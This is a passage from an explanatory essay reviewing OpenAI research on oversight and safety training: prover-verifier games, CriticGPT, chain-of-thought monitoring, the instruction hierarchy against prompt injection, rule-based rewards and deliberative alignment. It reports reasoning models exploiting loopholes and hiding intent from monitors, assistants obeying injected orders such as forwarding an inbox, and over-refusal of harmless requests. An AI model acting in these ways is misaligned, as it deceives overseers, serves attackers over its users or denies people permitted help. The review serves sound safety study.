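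The legibility tax may be avoidable. In OpenAI's experiment, one model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution for readers. Kim and Lee (2026) built a version of this with small open-weight models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness and froze it, then trained a translator to keep the solver's answer and present it in a form the verifier can check. The solver scored 57.0% on a grade-school math test, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game rose from 9.6% to 22.3%.

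In that comparison, the ordinary game kept only about 27% of the available gain, much less than the half that OpenAI reported. The baseline may have been unusually weak. Kim and Lee note that its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain some of the gap. They ran no study with human judges, so their result shows that the loss of accuracy can be eliminated, but not that people find the translations easier to check. A translation counts as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, so it may give a clean argument that has nothing to do with how the solver got there.

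### CriticGPT: a second model that looks for bugs

CriticGPT is a GPT-4-family model that reads a question and the code ChatGPT wrote in response, quotes the lines it flags as faulty and explains why. OpenAI trained it with RLHF and needed code with known bugs so that raters could tell good critiques from bad ones.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes how contractors made this data by inserting bugs into code written by ChatGPT. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists instead creates references to the same list, so editing one changes them all. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran an existing critic model on the code and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

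The same contractor then compared four critiques of the code, three from models and one based on their own explanation. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained the reward model on the overall ratings. Critics trained without the tampered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because raters disagree more when they have no known bug to refer to.

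For the main evaluation, the researchers used mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and compared critiques from different sources. Other contractors rated these critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred CriticGPT's to human ones 63% of the time. The people who wrote the human critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per critique and could run the code.

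In another test, reviewers started from a CriticGPT critique and could edit, delete or add comments. Raters preferred the result to an unassisted person's critique 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes assisted people as outperforming unassisted ones, which slightly overstates the evidence, because the 60% measures only which critique raters preferred. That rate is also no higher than the 63% for CriticGPT alone. The benefit of involving a person was fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than in CriticGPT's own critiques.

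The paper reports 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. The 95% interval for assisted reviewers is roughly 56% to 65%, so the preference is probably real but modest.

The "naturally occurring" errors are also a limited test. They were included because a human rater had already noticed them, so the set leaves out the mistakes that people overlook. The inserted bugs were harder to find, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques on these more than 80% of the time, but people had invented those bugs and CriticGPT had trained on similar ones. The researchers found that, without the search step described below, CriticGPT had learned to pass over kinds of error that were rare among inserted bugs.

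ChatGPT training data that one rater had called flawless gives a better indication that critics can find what people miss. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave answers first rated flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a confident critique may also have swayed the rater.

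### Finding bugs and inventing them

A critic that makes more claims will catch more bugs, but it will also invent more. The researchers controlled this with a search procedure. CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques of the same code, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + b \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticizes two passages, while another scores 0.6 and criticizes five. With $b = 0.1$ the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique wins. With $b = 0.2$ they are 1.4 and 1.6, and the longer one wins. OpenAI could therefore adjust the balance without retraining the model, but the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF data collection for each setting, which was too expensive.

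For the same reason, they never tested whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help produce a better chatbot. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but noted that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. The code samples were short, the study did not examine bugs spread over many lines, and CriticGPT still invented problems quite often.

### What the two human studies measure

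Kirchner and colleagues used problems with known answers to measure whether judges reached the correct verdict. The main CriticGPT results measure which critique another contractor preferred and whether a critique mentioned a known bug. A reviewer can write a more thorough critique and still reach the wrong verdict about the code.

The CriticGPT experiment closest to the problem that motivated the team was also closer to Kirchner's measure, but it mostly failed. The researchers gave contractors two solutions to each of a set of difficult programming-contest problems, one that passed its tests and one that didn't. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that critiques did not significantly improve their choices. This was an early critic without the search procedure, and the researchers gave it only one attempt,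 though they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions.

### Later work on checking code and reasoning

OpenAI planned in 2024 to bring models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labeling. By December 2025 it was using a different kind of code reviewer daily. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for deployment. Trębacz had designed CriticGPT's search procedure. The new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. The team accepted missing some bugs to reduce bad comments, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

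They recommend the opposite balance for checks used during training, where false alarms do less harm and missed errors do more. This partly answers the question CriticGPT left open, but it is a design principle rather than the experiment CriticGPT's researchers had wanted.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehavior. In their 2024 work on legibility, Kirchner and colleagues warned that training the chain of thought to look a certain way might encourage a model to hide its intent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this happened. A second model that read the chains of thought could catch reasoning models exploiting loopholes, but penalizing the "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehavior and made the models hide what they were doing.

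OpenAI has since tried to avoid grading the chain of thought. It later found that it had accidentally done this while training some models, but concluded that the damage was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A separate translator fits the policy of not grading the chain of thought better than the original prover-verifier game does, because developers can train the explanation for readers without grading the reasoning.

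Even reasoning that nobody grades may become less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improved how well models perform without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write in it. The researchers expect larger models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although they call their measures of both abilities imperfect. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's models using probes of their internal activity, AI reviewers and human responders.

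## Training models to follow written rules: three methods compared with baselines

OpenAI's product safety staff had an easier problem than the Superalignment team because they could usually describe the answer they wanted. For example, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and it should ignore instructions on a web page to email the user's conversation to a stranger. The hard part was getting a model to do this reliably without over-refusal (refusing requests that the policy allows). OpenAI published three training methods, in April, July and December 2024, and compared each with models trained differently.

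### The instruction hierarchy

A deployed chatbot reads a system message with general instructions from the app's developer, requests from the user, and text returned by tools such as web search. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that models were easy to attack because they often gave all this text the same priority. In one of their examples, an email assistant opens a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and obeys. Such an order is a prompt injection, text placed in a model's input to make it follow someone other than the developer or user it serves.

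"The Instruction Hierarchy" proposes ranking instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, then tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car sales bot, "speak in Spanish" is aligned, while "sell me a car for $1" and an off-topic question about fluid dynamics are misaligned. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can continue without following it, and otherwise refuse.

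To make training data for aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into "write a poem," "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines." They placed the pieces at different levels and trained the chatbot to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower instruction. For web browsing, they rewarded an attacker model for confusing the chatbot with text planted in search results, then trained the chatbot to answer as it had with the clean results. They treated every instruction in tool output, including web pages, as misaligned.

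Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a model fine-tuned the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract a password. They do not state in the text whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If the baseline resisted 30% of attacks, a gain of 63 points would raise that to 93%, but a relative gain of 63% would raise it to only 49%.

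Over-refusal got worse on two tests. One consisted of harmless questions about the system message, such as whether the model had a browser, and the other consisted of harmless requests embedded in jailbreak text. The researchers designed both tests to target likely weaknesses and expected no noticeable loss in ordinary use.

The model may resist more jailbreaks because it learned to resist anything that looks like an attack, not because it learned the ranking. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, where a model that follows the ranking has no reason to resist them. This would also explain why the model refused more of the harmless requests that were written to look like jailbreaks.

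### Attackers who keep trying

Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *The Instruction Hierarchy*, called the paper OpenAI's most detailed yet on prompt injection, but objected that an improvement is not enough because an attacker who fails can keep trying until something works. Training makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, and someone who gives a model access to private email may need a guarantee. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

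*IHEval*, a benchmark from February 2025, objected instead that OpenAI had tested only GPT models, on unreleased data and with safety-related instructions. The objection about data is a little unfair, since several of the attacks came from public prompt-injection games, but the tests did not show how models handle everyday conflicts between instructions.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models follow the system message when the user contradicts it. They gave six models 1,200 prompts in which the two made incompatible demands, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. Given only one demand, GPT-4o met it about 86–91% of the time. When the demands conflicted, GPT-4o followed only the system message in 40.8% of cases on average, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 45.8%. The other four models, from other developers, scored between 9.6% and 29.9%. Telling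 GPT-4o to always follow the system message's constraint raised its score to 63.8% on the simpler prompts. No attacker was involved, so these failures are not security holes in themselves, but developers could not rely on the system message taking priority over the user, even for the length of an answer.

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026, by which time it had added a separate level for developers. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says OpenAI trains its models to rank system instructions over developer instructions, developer over user, and user over tool. This order comes from the "chain of command" in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

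Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turned the ranking into a formal rule. The model starts with $P_0$, the set of all possible responses, and goes down the ranking. The set $A_i$ contains the responses that the $i$-th role would accept. If $P_{i-1}$ and $A_i$ overlap, the model keeps only the shared responses, so $P_i = P_{i-1} \cap A_i$. If they don't, it ignores that role's instruction, and $P_i = P_{i-1}$.

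The model follows a user's instruction if some response could satisfy both it and the system message. Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a data format. The model will include the word "kiwi" if the user asks, because valid JSON can contain that word, but it will ignore a request for plain prose, because no response could satisfy both instructions. This rule seems more permissive than the 2024 version. Under it, a question about fluid dynamics does not conflict with "you are a car sales bot" unless the developer also told the bot to stay on topic.

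The new training tasks were simple enough for a short Python program to grade. While the model trained, an attacker model kept rewriting the lower-ranked message to find versions that made the model fail. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as failure. When the researchers left out the tasks with harmless requests, the average safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

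Training on all the tasks raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model's score on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. It became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

Testing on a fixed set does not address Willison's objection, so Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went, usually with a $510 bounty to share for each combination of model and task type. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, or 7.1% when a second check screened its answers. Each attempt against the trained model had about a 0.4% chance of success, but the attackers made 52 attempts per task on average.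 Training made attacks take much more effort, as OpenAI hoped, but persistent attackers still sometimes succeeded. The trained model was internal, so these figures are not for a released product.

Other researchers have since extended the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels and reports that no earlier published method used more than three or four. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) covers instructions hidden in images, which the 2024 paper left for future work, and describes a benchmark with up to 12 levels.

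### Rule-based rewards

The instruction hierarchy covers whose instructions a model should follow, but not how it should refuse. Human raters can teach models to refuse badly. When OpenAI asked raters to rank answers about self-harm, some favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) gave most of the raters' safety work to a language model that answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

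One example is the request "How to create a bomb." The researchers' policy classifies it as criminal advice and calls for a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, without a lecture. The researchers broke these requirements down into propositions about the answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language." A grader model reads the request, the answer and one proposition, and can reply only yes or no. The method uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes." This type of refusal has 15 such probabilities, plus five more that combine them into overall classes such as "ideal."

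The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ adds a weighted sum of these numbers, $\phi_i$, to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

The table shows this for three answers to the bomb request, with invented numbers and only three propositions.

| Answer | Reward model's score | Apology (weight +1) | Judgmental (weight −2) | Disallowed content (weight −4) | Total |
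|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −2.5 |

The reward model alone would have ranked the instructions first. To find weights that correct this, the researchers generated four answers of varying quality for each prompt and minimized a hinge loss, averaged over pairs in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$:

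$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\big)$$

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. In the table, the short refusal scores 1.3 points higher than the lecture, so that pair adds nothing to the loss. If the weight on judgmental language were only −1, the totals would be 1.0 and 0.5 and the loss would be 0.5, so the fitting procedure would make the penalty larger. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

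People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts. The largest grader agreed with the labels 93.6% of the time, though this may overstate its accuracy because the prompts were tuned on the same answers. The smallest agreed only 44% of the time, so the method needs a capable grader.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI also replaces human safety ratings with a model's judgments, but its principles are more general. For example, the model may be asked to choose the less harmful response, and it must decide what counts as harmful. Constitutional AI uses these judgments to train a reward model, whereas OpenAI's method applies its narrower rules directly during the chatbot's training.

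### The safest model got the lowest score

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second also on human safety ratings, and the third with rule-based rewards. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The last column of the table comes from a separate automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

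| Training | Safe | Not over-refusing | F1 | Safe on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, $2SU/(S+U)$, which is high only when both are high. The model trained with human safety data gave no unsafe answers, but it had the lowest F1, below a model with no safety data, because it refused about 15% of the harmless requests. F1 gives a point of safety and a point of helpfulness about equal weight when the two scores are close. That may suit a general chatbot, but a company that considers one set of bomb instructions worse than a dozen needless refusals would choose the model trained with human safety data despite its low F1.

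The human evaluation also makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it was. Its safety score appears to cover answers to all 353 prompts, 283 of which were harmless. The reported margins of error fit a sample of several hundred answers, far more than the 70 prompts that called for a refusal. On WildChat, where every prompt had been flagged as unsafe, the same model gave an unsafe answer almost a third of the time.

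Rule-based rewards also did worse on WildChat, where the model trained with them gave unsafe answers about 4% of the time, against 0.2% for the model trained with human safety data. These figures rely on the same propositions used in training, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the training and the test could share errors. They therefore also scored the answers with Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, which gave failure rates of 4.8% and 1.2%, a smaller gap in the same direction.

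The first version of the human-data baseline refused every harmless request in the test set, because the raters' data had too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers fixed the data by hand and used the second version for the comparison. Another round of fixes might have further narrowed the gap with the rule-based model. The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. On XSTest, a public set of harmless questions with alarming wording ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the human-data model avoided over-refusal 95.5% of the time and the rule-based model 99.5%.

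OpenAI's post *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company had used rule-based rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. The post also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases.

### Deliberative alignment and safe completions

Training with rule-based rewards gives the policy to the grader but not to the chatbot, which has to learn the rules from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a reasoning model the text of the policy so that it can apply the rules in its chain of thought.

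OpenAI started with a model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant policy in the system message, had the model reason about prompts and answer them, and kept the good examples. It then removed the policy from those examples and fine-tuned the model on them, so the model learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the policy. In OpenAI's example, the finished model decodes a request disguised with a simple cipher, recognizes the trick, recalls the rule against helping with crimes, and refuses.

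OpenAI used the method for its o-series models and reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless prompts. However, o1 also differed from those models in general reasoning ability, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning the policy.

In August 2025 OpenAI moved away from training models to either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this approach works badly for dual-use requests, where a general answer is safe but a detailed one could help someone do harm. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks. The older o3 model treated the request as well-intentioned and answered in full, while GPT-5 withheld the specifics and suggested safer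 sources. The new training penalizes unsafe answers by severity and rewards safe ones for helpfulness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe.

### Rules that nobody can write or check

These comparisons test whether a model follows rules that its designers already had. Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have agreed on a policy, and say their method is harder to apply where quality is subjective, as in judging an essay. For such tasks, they suggest using rules to forbid specific faults, such as slang, and human ratings to cover the rest. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because a Python program cannot grade them objectively. The model still improved on safety tests that needed a language model as judge. This is some evidence that training on cases that are easy to grade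 carries over to harder ones, although someone could still recognize a bad answer on those tests.

In other cases the rule is easy to write, but nobody can tell whether the model followed it. For example, if the rule is that code must contain no security holes, a grader that misses a hole will reward the flawed program, just as human raters do when they miss a bug. Giving the grader the policy, as deliberative alignment does, would not help it find the hole. The Superalignment team had worked on scalable oversight for this situation, but none of the three methods' main comparisons included it.
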